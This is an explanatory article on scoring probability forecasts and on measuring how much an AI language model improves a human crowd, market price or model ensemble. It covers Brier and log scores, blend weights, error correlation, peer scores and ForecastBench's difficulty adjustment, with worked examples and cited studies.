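# Measuring What an AI Model Adds to a Crowd or Ensemble

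## What does it mean for a model to add something to a crowd?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. People who need such forecasts usually combine several into a crowd aggregate, which may be the average answer in a survey, the median on a forecasting website or the price in a betting market. Epidemiologists and weather services do the same with statistical models, and call a set of forecasters with a rule for combining them an ensemble. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now also produce probability forecasts, and researchers commonly judge them by comparing their accuracy with that of a human crowd.

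Comparing a model's performance with the crowd's does not show how much information the model adds. A model can match the crowd by repeating its forecasts, which adds nothing. Another model may do somewhat worse than the crowd and still have information the crowd lacks. To measure what a model adds, we combine its forecast with the crowd's and check whether the result improves on the crowd's forecast alone. This requires a way to score probabilities.

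### Scoring a probability

The most widely used score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from issuing whatever forecast earned good marks instead of the one they believed. His remedy takes the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages it over all questions:

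Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) still uses it. Scores for the same forecasts can therefore differ by a factor of two between papers.

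Why does the squared gap defeat the hedger? Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so her single best choice is to report honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea in 1956. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. In its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting website Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on whatever happened. For the chance of a six on a fair die, the honest answer of 1/6 then scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80.

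The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is measured in nats, and higher is better, up to a maximum of 0. The log score is also proper. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = q. In the die example, the honest forecast of 1/6 scores −0.45 on average, and a forecast of 5% scores −0.54.

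The two scores differ most at the extremes. Under the log score, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. If she gives zero probability to an event that then happens, her score is minus infinity, and so is her average over any number of questions. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared forecasts of solar flares and found that the Korean Space Weather Agency did better than Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but infinitely worse on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even when the data are unlimited. Anyone who reports that a model beat a crowd therefore needs to say which score they used.

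Calibration is narrower than accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she puts at 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Brier's paper contains ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. Someone who had answered 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. On the modern scale that person scores 0.21, and the real forecasts scored better, at 0.095. The difference comes from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen.

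The distinction matters for crowds because anyone can correct poor calibration without learning anything about the events. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system's raw probabilities were too close to 0.5, and a fixed formula that moved them towards 0 or 1 improved the Brier score on 498 questions from 0.114 to 0.108.

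### What counts as the crowd's forecast

The plain mean is the most popular method for combining experts' forecasts, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) also lists the geometric mean and the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), converted back into a probability. It quotes a definition of the "wisdom of crowds" in which the average of the judges beats the average judge, but not necessarily the best one.

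The distance of outliers from the other answers affects a crowd's mean but not its median, so the choice between the two can matter a good deal. In a public survey with about 49 answers per question, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.159 for the mean answer and 0.145 for the median, where lower is better. A model with a score of 0.150 would have beaten the public's mean but lost to its median. For superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, the choice hardly mattered (0.112 for the mean, 0.111 for the median).

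Market prices are a less obvious kind of aggregate. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 70 cents, most people read the price as a probability of 0.7. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that when risk-neutral traders disagree, the price only narrows their average belief to an interval centered on that price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that the price and the average belief are usually close under a broad class of models. So although a price isn't itself a mean of traders' beliefs, it is probably a fair stand-in for one.

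### Three questions that are easy to confuse

For any of these aggregates, we can ask whether a model is as accurate as the crowd, whether it is more accurate, and whether adding it improves the crowd's forecast. An invented example with four forecasting questions shows how the answers can differ. Model A disagrees with the crowd on all four questions, and Model B copies the crowd except for a small change on the last.

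| Question | Outcome | Crowd | Model A | Model B | Crowd averaged with A | Crowd averaged with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.138 |
| Log score (higher is better) | | −0.463 | −0.468 | −0.434 | −0.438 | −0.448 |

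The crowd's squared gaps are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.145. Model A is slightly worse than the crowd and Model B is clearly better, so B would rank above A on a leaderboard. But the crowd gains more from A. A's marginal contribution, the change in the aggregate's accuracy when it joins, is 0.016, against 0.007 for B. A helps more because it was not wrong in the same direction as the crowd on question 4. Averaging with A shrinks the crowd's worst miss from 0.6 to 0.4, which outweighs the added error on questions 1 and 3. B makes almost the same mistake as the crowd (their errors are highly correlated), so averaging with B corrects little of it.

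A model that beats the crowd on the Brier score always improves it in an equal-weight average, because the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the midpoint of their two scores. B's average with the crowd scores almost exactly at that midpoint, so the crowd gained about as little as it could have from a model with B's score. A model that scores worse than the crowd can also improve it, as A does.

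Four questions are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to judge any forecaster. Without question 4, the crowd scores 0.073 alone and 0.118 with A, so adding A hurts instead of helping. The choice of score also matters, since the best forecast in the table is the crowd averaged with A by the Brier score but B alone by the log score.

Real systems produce the same pattern on far more data. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 forecasting questions, drawn from 322 actively traded markets at five dates each. The market price scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, so the system was less accurate. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, which was better than either alone.

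On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasting, the order was reversed, with the system scoring 0.075 and the market price 0.097. The blend scored 0.079, better than the price but worse than the system alone. The researchers' conclusion that the price had nothing to add looks poorly supported. With so few questions, the plausible range for the price's weight in the blend ran from zero to 0.58. The system also had the market price in its prompt when it scored 0.075, and scored 0.085 without it. Since the system's forecast already took the price into account, blending the price in again could add little.

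### Who needs which answer

An editor who will print only one number needs to know which source is most accurate alone. Model B would suit her even though it is nearly a copy of the crowd, as long as there is still a crowd to copy. She might also accept a model that only matches the crowd but costs less. On 64 live markets, Alur and colleagues reported scores of 0.100 for their system and 0.111 for the market, and said the sample was too small to separate them. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. To show that a model matches the crowd, researchers need to set a margin in advance and test enough questions to establish that the gap falls within it.

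Somebody who already runs a crowd has a different problem, because including a near-copy of an existing member takes effort and changes almost nothing. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined the forecasts of more than 90 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the result as its official short-term forecast. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, examined what individual models had added to such ensembles. In one week of December 2021, the least accurate of nine models for deaths in Massachusetts was also the most valuable, because its forecast was too high while the others were too low. An organiser who had pruned the ensemble by accuracy alone would have removed that week's most useful member, although over the whole period the more accurate models generally contributed more. Kim, Shandross and colleagues (2026), in *modelimportance*,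 have since turned the calculation into software for the organisers of forecasting hubs, of which they counted 31 in March 2026.

The hardest case is deciding whether to trust an AI over people. This requires comparing the AI's forecast with the best forecast people can make together, without showing the people's forecast to the model. A positive contribution is not enough, since Model A contributes plenty and is still worse than the crowd. A high rank among individual forecasters is not enough either, whether it comes from raw accuracy or from a relative measure such as Metaculus's peer score, because the alternative to the AI is the people's combined forecast. The decision also depends on whether the people still improve the AI's forecast. If they do, dropping them loses information even when the AI alone is more accurate than they are.

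### A contribution to what, and when?

Budescu and Chen define a person's contribution as the difference between the crowd's score with and without that person. The number means little unless one also specifies the crowd, the combination rule, the questions and the point in time.

The invented example shows how much the first two matter. Once A has joined the crowd, averaging in a second, identical copy of A worsens the Brier score from 0.129 to 0.135, even though the copy is just as accurate as the original. If the crowd's forecast is instead the mean of nine people's forecasts and A is added as a tenth with equal weight, the score falls only to 0.139, because A has a tenth of the weight instead of half. The questions matter too, since the Bridgewater system was less accurate than the price on one set and more accurate on another.

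Timing is the easiest condition to overlook. Traders in a market can respond to news until the event is settled, while a language model without a search tool has no information from after its training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares models with two prices from the prediction site Manifold, the final price and the price on the date when a model's training data stopped. Even against prices from August 2025, the latest cutoff among the models, the Brier score of their average forecast was 2.01 times the market's (lower is better). Missing news is a much less plausible explanation for that gap than for a gap with the final price.

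A late price can also be a less accurate probability than an earlier one. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million bets on the winners of sports matches at the American exchange Kalshi. Prices closely matched actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near expiry. A model compared with those last prices could improve on the market by correcting the distortion, without any insight into the match.

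## How can a less accurate forecaster improve a more accurate crowd?

Model A in the invented example scored slightly worse than the crowd but still improved it, because it did well on the question where the crowd did worst. Whether a less accurate model improves the crowd depends on the size of the crowd's errors, the size of the model's errors, and how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

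### The error of a blend

A forecaster's error on a question is the forecast probability minus the outcome. Let c be the crowd's root mean squared error, which is the square root of its Brier score, and let m be the model's. The error correlation r is the average product of the two errors, divided by c·m. It equals the ordinary correlation coefficient if neither forecaster runs too high or too low on average. In the invented example, r is 0.75 for Model A and 0.999 for Model B, the near-copy.

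Now give the model a weight w and the crowd the remaining 1 − w. The blend's error on each question is the same weighted average of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over questions gives

squared error of the blend = (1 − w)²c² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·c·m

As w goes from 0 to 1, this traces a parabola that starts at c² and ends at m². Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight on the model:

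best w = (c² − r·c·m) / (c² + m² − 2r·c·m)

The denominator is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive whenever they differ. The numerator, and therefore the model's weight, is positive exactly when r is below c/m. So a model whose errors are 20% larger than the crowd's should get some weight if r is below 0.83. If its errors are twice as large, r must be below 0.5.

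This result goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Bates and Granger observed that most statisticians and businessmen tried to find the better forecast and threw away the other, although it "nearly always contains some useful independent information".

A model that adds random noise to the crowd's forecast illustrates why the threshold is c/m. Its errors are the crowd's errors plus the noise, so r is exactly c/m and the model's best weight is zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, mention this case in their study of what happens above the threshold, where the best weight is negative. There the model tends to exaggerate the crowd's mistakes, so the best blend moves away from the model's forecast. In practice, most people set negative weights to zero.

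*Screen Before You Add* (Mambelli, Rozza and Motta, 2026) derives a form of the condition that is easier to check, for ensembles whose existing weights are already the best possible. A less accurate model should get weight exactly when its mean squared difference from the crowd is larger than the gap between their Brier scores.

### The combination rule can decide the answer

Suppose a crowd has c = 0.30, a model has m = 0.36, and the correlation r is 0.7. Because r is below the threshold of 0.83, the model should get some weight. The formula gives a weight of 0.0144/0.0684, or about 0.21.

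| Weight on the model | Squared error of the blend |
|---|---|
| 0 (crowd alone) | 0.090 |
| 0.10 | 0.088 |
| 0.21 (best) | 0.087 |
| 0.42 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 0.093 |
| 1 (model alone) | 0.130 |

The model improves the crowd a little at the best weight, and any weight up to about 0.42, twice the best one, gives some improvement. Equal weights make the crowd worse, and would help only if r were below 0.65. One person could therefore report that this model "adds nothing" and another that it adds 0.003, and both could be right because they used different weighting rules.

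The best weight depends on c, m and r, which nobody knows in advance. They have to be estimated from past questions, and the estimates can be badly wrong when two forecasts are very similar. On model B's four questions, for example, the formula gives B a weight of 12 and the crowd a weight of −11. This blend magnifies B's small change on question 4 from 0.05 to 0.60, which happens to give exactly the right answer. If B made a similar change in the wrong direction on a fifth question, the blend would magnify that error just as much. Radchenko and colleagues find more generally that when forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, a minor change in the inputs causes a large change in the weights.

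This helps explain what forecasters call the combination puzzle, which is that simple averages often beat sophisticated weights that should in theory do better. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a review of more than fifty years of research. Equal weights are rarely the best ones, but they avoid the error that comes from estimating weights.

With enough data, learned weights can outperform an equal-weight average. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from pairs of language models on ForecastBench, where each pair shared more than 1,000 questions. An equal-weight average did at least as well as both of its members in 66% of 1,121 pairs. With weights learned on half the data and tested on the other half, the figure was 96%. This difference may overstate the benefit of weighting the models differently.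 The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall, and the random split could put related parts of one question in both halves.

Adding a model can lower an ensemble's accuracy even when the weights are learned. Mambelli and colleagues added each of twelve small language models to an ensemble that answered questions in 15 families of tasks, and refitted all the weights each time. Every model lowered accuracy on new questions in at least one family. Even Falcon-H1, the most accurate model on its own, helped in nine families and hurt in three. Econometricians have tests for whether a weight differs from zero by more than chance, and *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) extends them to probability forecasts.

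### Disagreement and the ambiguity decomposition

For an average of any number of forecasts, there is an exact formula that separates accuracy from disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, and it holds for people and markets too:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members around the average

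They called the spread "ambiguity", so the formula is known as the ambiguity decomposition. In Question 4 of the invented example, the crowd gave 0.40, Model A gave 0.80, and the event happened. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average forecast is 0.60, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the spread, since each forecast lies 0.20 from the average and 0.20 squared is 0.04.

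The spread does not depend on the outcome, so an organiser can calculate it before any question has resolved. Since it is never negative, the squared error of the averaged forecast is never higher than the members' average squared error. To improve on the crowd, though, the averaged forecast must have a lower error than the crowd alone, so more diversity is not always better. With c = 0.30, m = 0.36 and r = 0.7, the two members' average squared error is 0.110 and their spread is 0.017, which leaves 0.093 for the averaged forecast. This is lower than the members' average but higher than the crowd's 0.090. A model that produced random numbers would add a lot of spread but even more error. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

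### Noise and information

Averaging can help for two reasons. If two forecasters have read the same reports and understood them equally well, but each adds some random error in turning that understanding into a number, averaging cancels some of the error. Averaging also combines information when each forecaster has read a report the other hasn't seen, because the average draws on both reports.

The first effect is unusually easy to isolate in language models, because the same model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this with 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The 2026 study found that repeated answers from one model scatter independently around that model's own mean, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Averaging the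 answers removes this scatter but not the error in the model's mean. These mean errors were similar across models, with a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme questions.

Averaging the forecasts of hundreds of people already removes most of their random error. A model that substantially improves the crowd's forecast must therefore add something else, such as different information, a better reading of the same information, or a bias opposite to the crowd's, as the least accurate COVID-19 model did in Massachusetts.

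### Why an average can be too cautious

When forecasters have different information, even the best weighted average of their forecasts may not make full use of it. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it. Two people each find one piece of evidence, the two pieces are independent given the outcome, and each piece alone justifies a forecast of 70%. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces should be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

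If both people had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right. So the right correction depends on how much their information overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) builds a mathematical framework around this idea. In it, every forecaster is calibrated given what she knows, and all disagreement comes from differences in information or in how people use it. The ideal forecast would use everything that anyone in the group knows. No practical method can be expected to match it, because whoever combines the forecasts sees only the probabilities, not the evidence behind them.

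Extremizing a combined probability means pushing it towards 0 or 1, often by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than one. In the example the right number is 2, and with complete overlap it would be 1. Peng and colleagues credit a second reason for extremizing to earlier work by Baron and others. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, a forecaster who thinks something is nearly certain can err much further downwards than upwards, so random errors pull averages towards the middle.

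Extremizing away from 50% makes sense only if 50% is a sensible starting point. If an event had a 10% chance to begin with and two people each had separate evidence that raised it to 20%, their combined evidence would justify 36%. The correct adjustment moves the average towards 50%, because it moves away from the starting point of 10%.

If a crowd's average is too cautious, a model that copies it and moves each forecast slightly closer to 0% or 100% will improve it, even if the model has no information of its own about the events. A fair test of what the model adds would first extremize the crowd's forecast, using past questions to decide how far, and then check whether the model still helps.

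### How similar are language models' errors?

Many people now average the answers of several language models in the hope that their errors will cancel. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and contrasts these correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for people in a crowd.

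That conclusion seems too strong. Errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even between forecasters who have nothing in common. If there is a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, every sensible forecaster is wrong by about 0.7 in the same direction. The comparison with people is fair only if their errors come from similar questions. Averaging can also still improve accuracy when the correlation is 0.77. Claude was the most accurate of the three, with a Brier score of 0.161, but Spiro's figures imply that a plain average of all three would have scored about 0.150.

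They also show how much harder it is for a model to help a good crowd. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on these questions, which puts the threshold for Claude at 0.72. Its errors would have to be less correlated with the crowd's than they were with those of either rival model. (Some of the questions had probably resolved before the models' training ended, so even this comparison may flatter the models.)

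Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of chance outcomes because each has a definite right answer and several wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse, since it also counted the weakest model as much as the strongest.

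### What another model is worth

If n models are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation r, the squared error of their average is a single model's squared error multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n. With r = 0.77, adding a second model removes 11.5% of the squared error, and adding eight more removes about another 9 percentage points. Adding further models can't reduce it below 77% of a single model's squared error.

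The same formula converts a group of models into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models, whose answers had a correlation of 0.52, were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Models also give the same answers when they are all correct, so 1.6 probably understates what the extra models contributed.

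Models from different research groups have the same limit. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining 28 COVID-19 models would have reduced error by 97% if their errors had been unbiased and independent. The actual reduction was 34%.

So which models are in an ensemble matters more than how many. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best team took two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than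 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other.

The researchers, from the forecasting company Mantic, used only 113 questions, chose the best team on the same questions they scored it on, and gave no confidence intervals. Differences this small could easily be luck. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that diversity helps. It compared ensembles selected for diversity with others of similar ability on ten benchmarks. The diverse ensembles' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten, though often only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they were wrong on 9.0% of questions, compared with 9.9% for the other ensembles.

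## What do peer scores and other crowd-relative scores measure?

The formulas for blending forecasts require every forecaster's error on every question, but forecasting websites and benchmarks usually publish just one number per forecaster, often a score relative to a crowd. A positive score of this kind usually means only that the forecaster did better than the crowd's average member, not that they improved the crowd's forecast.

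### Metaculus's scores

Metaculus derives all its scores from the log score. Its baseline score compares a forecast with that of someone who knows nothing, which on a yes-or-no question is 50%:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't.

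Baseline scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose Ann says 97% on a question where everyone else says 95%, Ben says 60% on a question where everyone else says 45%, and both events happen. Ann's baseline score is +96 and Ben's is +26, although Ben was much further ahead of the people around him. The peer score corrects for this by subtracting the other forecasters' average log score on the same question:

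peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the others)

Ann's peer score is +2 and Ben's is +29. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) expresses the same score as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability p to the geometric mean of the others' probabilities.

On any one question, all forecasters' peer scores add up to zero. With n forecasters, each one's log score counts with weight 1 in their own peer score and with weight −1/(n − 1) in each of the n − 1 others' peer scores, so these contributions cancel.

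The correction for difficulty depends on who else is answering. Ben's 60% would have scored −15 if the others had said 70%. A forecaster can also gain by choosing questions where the others are weak, and Metaculus acknowledges that a leaderboard of average peer scores may discourage strategic users from answering some questions. Luck is also a problem. When Metaculus first ranked users by average peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. It now adds imaginary questions scored at zero to any record with fewer than 40 questions, to bring the total up to 40.

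Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole life of a question and counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero, so a forecaster who joins halfway through and then holds a peer score of +20 ends up with +10. People who update often also tend to score better, whether or not their judgment is better. The spot peer score avoids both effects by using only the forecasts in place at one moment. By default, that moment is when Metaculus reveals its Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

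A head-to-head score compares two forecasts, either of which can be an aggregate. It is 100 times the difference between their log scores, so zero means equal accuracy. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* used it to compare the median forecast of nine AI bots with the median of ten professional forecasters in late 2024. The bots' median scored −11.3 on average. Converted from logarithms, that score means the bots' median typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals' median did (for example, 53% instead of 60%).

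### How a copier earns a positive peer score

Two people forecast an event at 90% and 30%. A third person does no research and submits the mean of their answers, 60%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | +75.2 | −166.6 |
| Second person | 30% | −89.6 | +125.3 |
| Copier | 60% | +14.4 | +41.3 |

The copier gets a positive score either way, but her marginal contribution is zero because the group's mean is 60% with or without her.

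This happens because the logarithm is concave, meaning its curve flattens as the probability rises. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 60% to 90% increases the log score by 0.41, while lowering it from 60% to 30% reduces the score by 0.69. The average of the two people's log scores is therefore lower than the log score of their average forecast. The same holds if the event doesn't happen, and for any number of people. Whenever the others disagree, someone who submits their mean gets a positive peer score, which increases as they disagree more.

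She doesn't need to copy the mean exactly, because in this group any forecast from about 52% to 73% earns a positive peer score whatever the outcome. If she averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities, she submits 66% and scores +24 either way.

Someone can even get a positive peer score while making the group's forecast worse. If the third person says 55% and the event happens, her peer score is +6, but she has lowered the group's mean forecast from 60% to 58%.

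Submitting the median doesn't guarantee a positive score. If two people say 90%, one says 30% and the event doesn't happen, the median forecast of 90% has a peer score of −65. Metaculus's Community Prediction still has a positive peer score overall. Metaculus explains that the aggregate is less noisy and less biased than most individual forecasters, and updates more often. This explanation depends on how crowds usually behave, whereas the gain from copying the mean follows from the arithmetic.

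Metaculus's older relative score would have given the copier zero. It was based on the logarithm of p divided by the probability that the median of the other forecasts gave the outcome. The median of 90% and 30% is 60%, the same as the copier's forecast. Metaculus began replacing this score with the peer score in late 2023, on an idea it credits to the forecaster Nuño Sempere. One reason was that the Community Prediction was so hard to beat that most users had negative relative scores, which many found demoralising. The company also wanted to be free to improve its aggregate without lowering everyone's scores. But the change moved the zero point from the crowd's combined forecast to its average member, which is a much easier standard.

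The difference between the two standards can be large. In a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the ten highest-ranked bots had average peer scores between +13 and +19 against the other bots. A team made from the leading bots scored −1.25 head-to-head against the professionals' median, which is too close to zero to tell the team and the professionals apart.

### Skill scores and edges over a price

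Weather forecasters have long compared forecasts with a reference by means of a skill score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes it as the gain over the reference, expressed as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. For the Brier score, this works out as

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

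A skill score of zero means no improvement on the reference, and a score of one means what *Kairosis* (2024) calls "unimprovable forecasting ability". In the invented four-question example, with the crowd's score of 0.145 as the reference, Model A has a skill score of −0.03 and Model B, the near-copy, has +0.10.

If we calculate the ratio for each question and then average, questions on which the reference was nearly right dominate the result, because their denominators are tiny. Suppose a market price is 98% and a forecaster believes the true chance is 90%. If the event happens, an honest forecast of 90% gets a skill score of −24 on that question. To maximise her expected score, she would have to report more than 99.9%. Dividing the forecaster's average Brier score by the reference's average avoids this incentive when there are many questions.

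A simpler approach is to subtract a forecaster's Brier score from the price's. The difference is her edge over the price, and a positive edge means she was more accurate. Researchers can also do this for single forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a 2026 study of forecasting tournaments, compares each forecast's Brier score with that of the crowd's median when the person made the forecast. This removes the effect of the question's difficulty and the advantage of forecasting late, when more news is available.

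*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) goes further and rescales the scores for each question and day to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The drawback is that a small disagreement on a question where nearly everyone agrees can count as much as a large one on a contested question.

### Subtracting the price does not change the order

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves that a leaderboard of edges over the market ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. It therefore doesn't rank them by what they know that the market doesn't.

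If all forecasters answer the same questions, the proof takes one line:

average edge = price's average Brier score − forecaster's average Brier score

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting each forecaster's score from it can't change their ranking, whatever the price was. In the invented example, Model A's edge over the crowd is −0.005 and Model B's is +0.014, so B ranks above A, as it does on the Brier score.

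The same argument applies to peer scores. If everyone answers every question, each forecaster's average peer score is the difference between her average log score and the whole group's average, multiplied by a positive constant. Peer scores therefore rank forecasters in the same order as log scores.

When forecasters answer different questions, the price's average score differs from one forecaster to the next, so ranking by edge can give a different order. Some of that difference reflects who happened to answer the easier questions. The usual remedy is to fit a statistical model that splits every score into parts:

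score = overall average + forecaster's skill + question's difficulty + leftover

We fit the model by minimizing the squared leftovers. We use Brier scores with a minus sign, so that higher is better, and turn them into edges by adding the price's Brier score on each question. Everyone who answered a question gets the same addition, so we can include it in that question's difficulty without changing the skills or leftovers. The best fit for the edges therefore has the same skills as the best fit for the Brier scores.

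Vaticinus Research confirmed both parts on real forecasts. In 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where all the language models in a round answered the same market questions, the rankings by Brier score and by raw edge were identical every time. The 23 superforecasters in the sample had answered different questions, and their two rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.36. One superforecaster came 15th on the Brier score and first on raw edge. After the adjustment for difficulty, that person came sixth whether the calculation started from Brier scores or from edges.

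The July 2024 round shows what a leaderboard of edges would reward. It had 130 entries, each a language model with a particular prompt style. Fourteen of the top 15, including the first-place entry (a version of GPT-4o), had the market price in their prompts. All 130 had negative edges, because the market price's Brier score was 0.069, better than the best entry's 0.100.

Vaticinus Research concludes that benchmarks should never publish rankings of models by edge. That seems right, but the edges are still useful, because readers who saw only the models' Brier scores could not have known that the market price beat every model.

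### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, needed to compare forecasters who had no questions in common. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and most of the models came later. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the institute's solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

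adjusted score = forecaster's squared error − question's difficulty + average difficulty of all questions

Suppose one forecaster has a raw Brier score of 0.14 on hard questions with an average difficulty of 0.15, and another has a raw score of 0.06 on easy questions with an average difficulty of 0.05. The second forecaster's raw score looks far better. But if the average difficulty of all questions is 0.10, their adjusted scores are 0.09 and 0.11, and the first forecaster's is better.

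ForecastBench measures difficulty in two ways. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On the tournament leaderboard, where models can use tools and see market prices, the difficulty of these questions is the squared error of the market's forecast. The other half come from datasets, such as share prices, and have no market forecast, so the institute estimates their difficulty with the kind of statistical model described above.

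The second method requires overlap in the questions forecasters answer. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them on dataset questions relies on other models that shared questions with each. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings are less certain when overlap is small.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the forecaster's edge from a constant. It can therefore change forecasters' ranking only when they answer different questions, which is the case it is meant for.

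The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, it reported these rank correlations between each score and true skill, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

| Score | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

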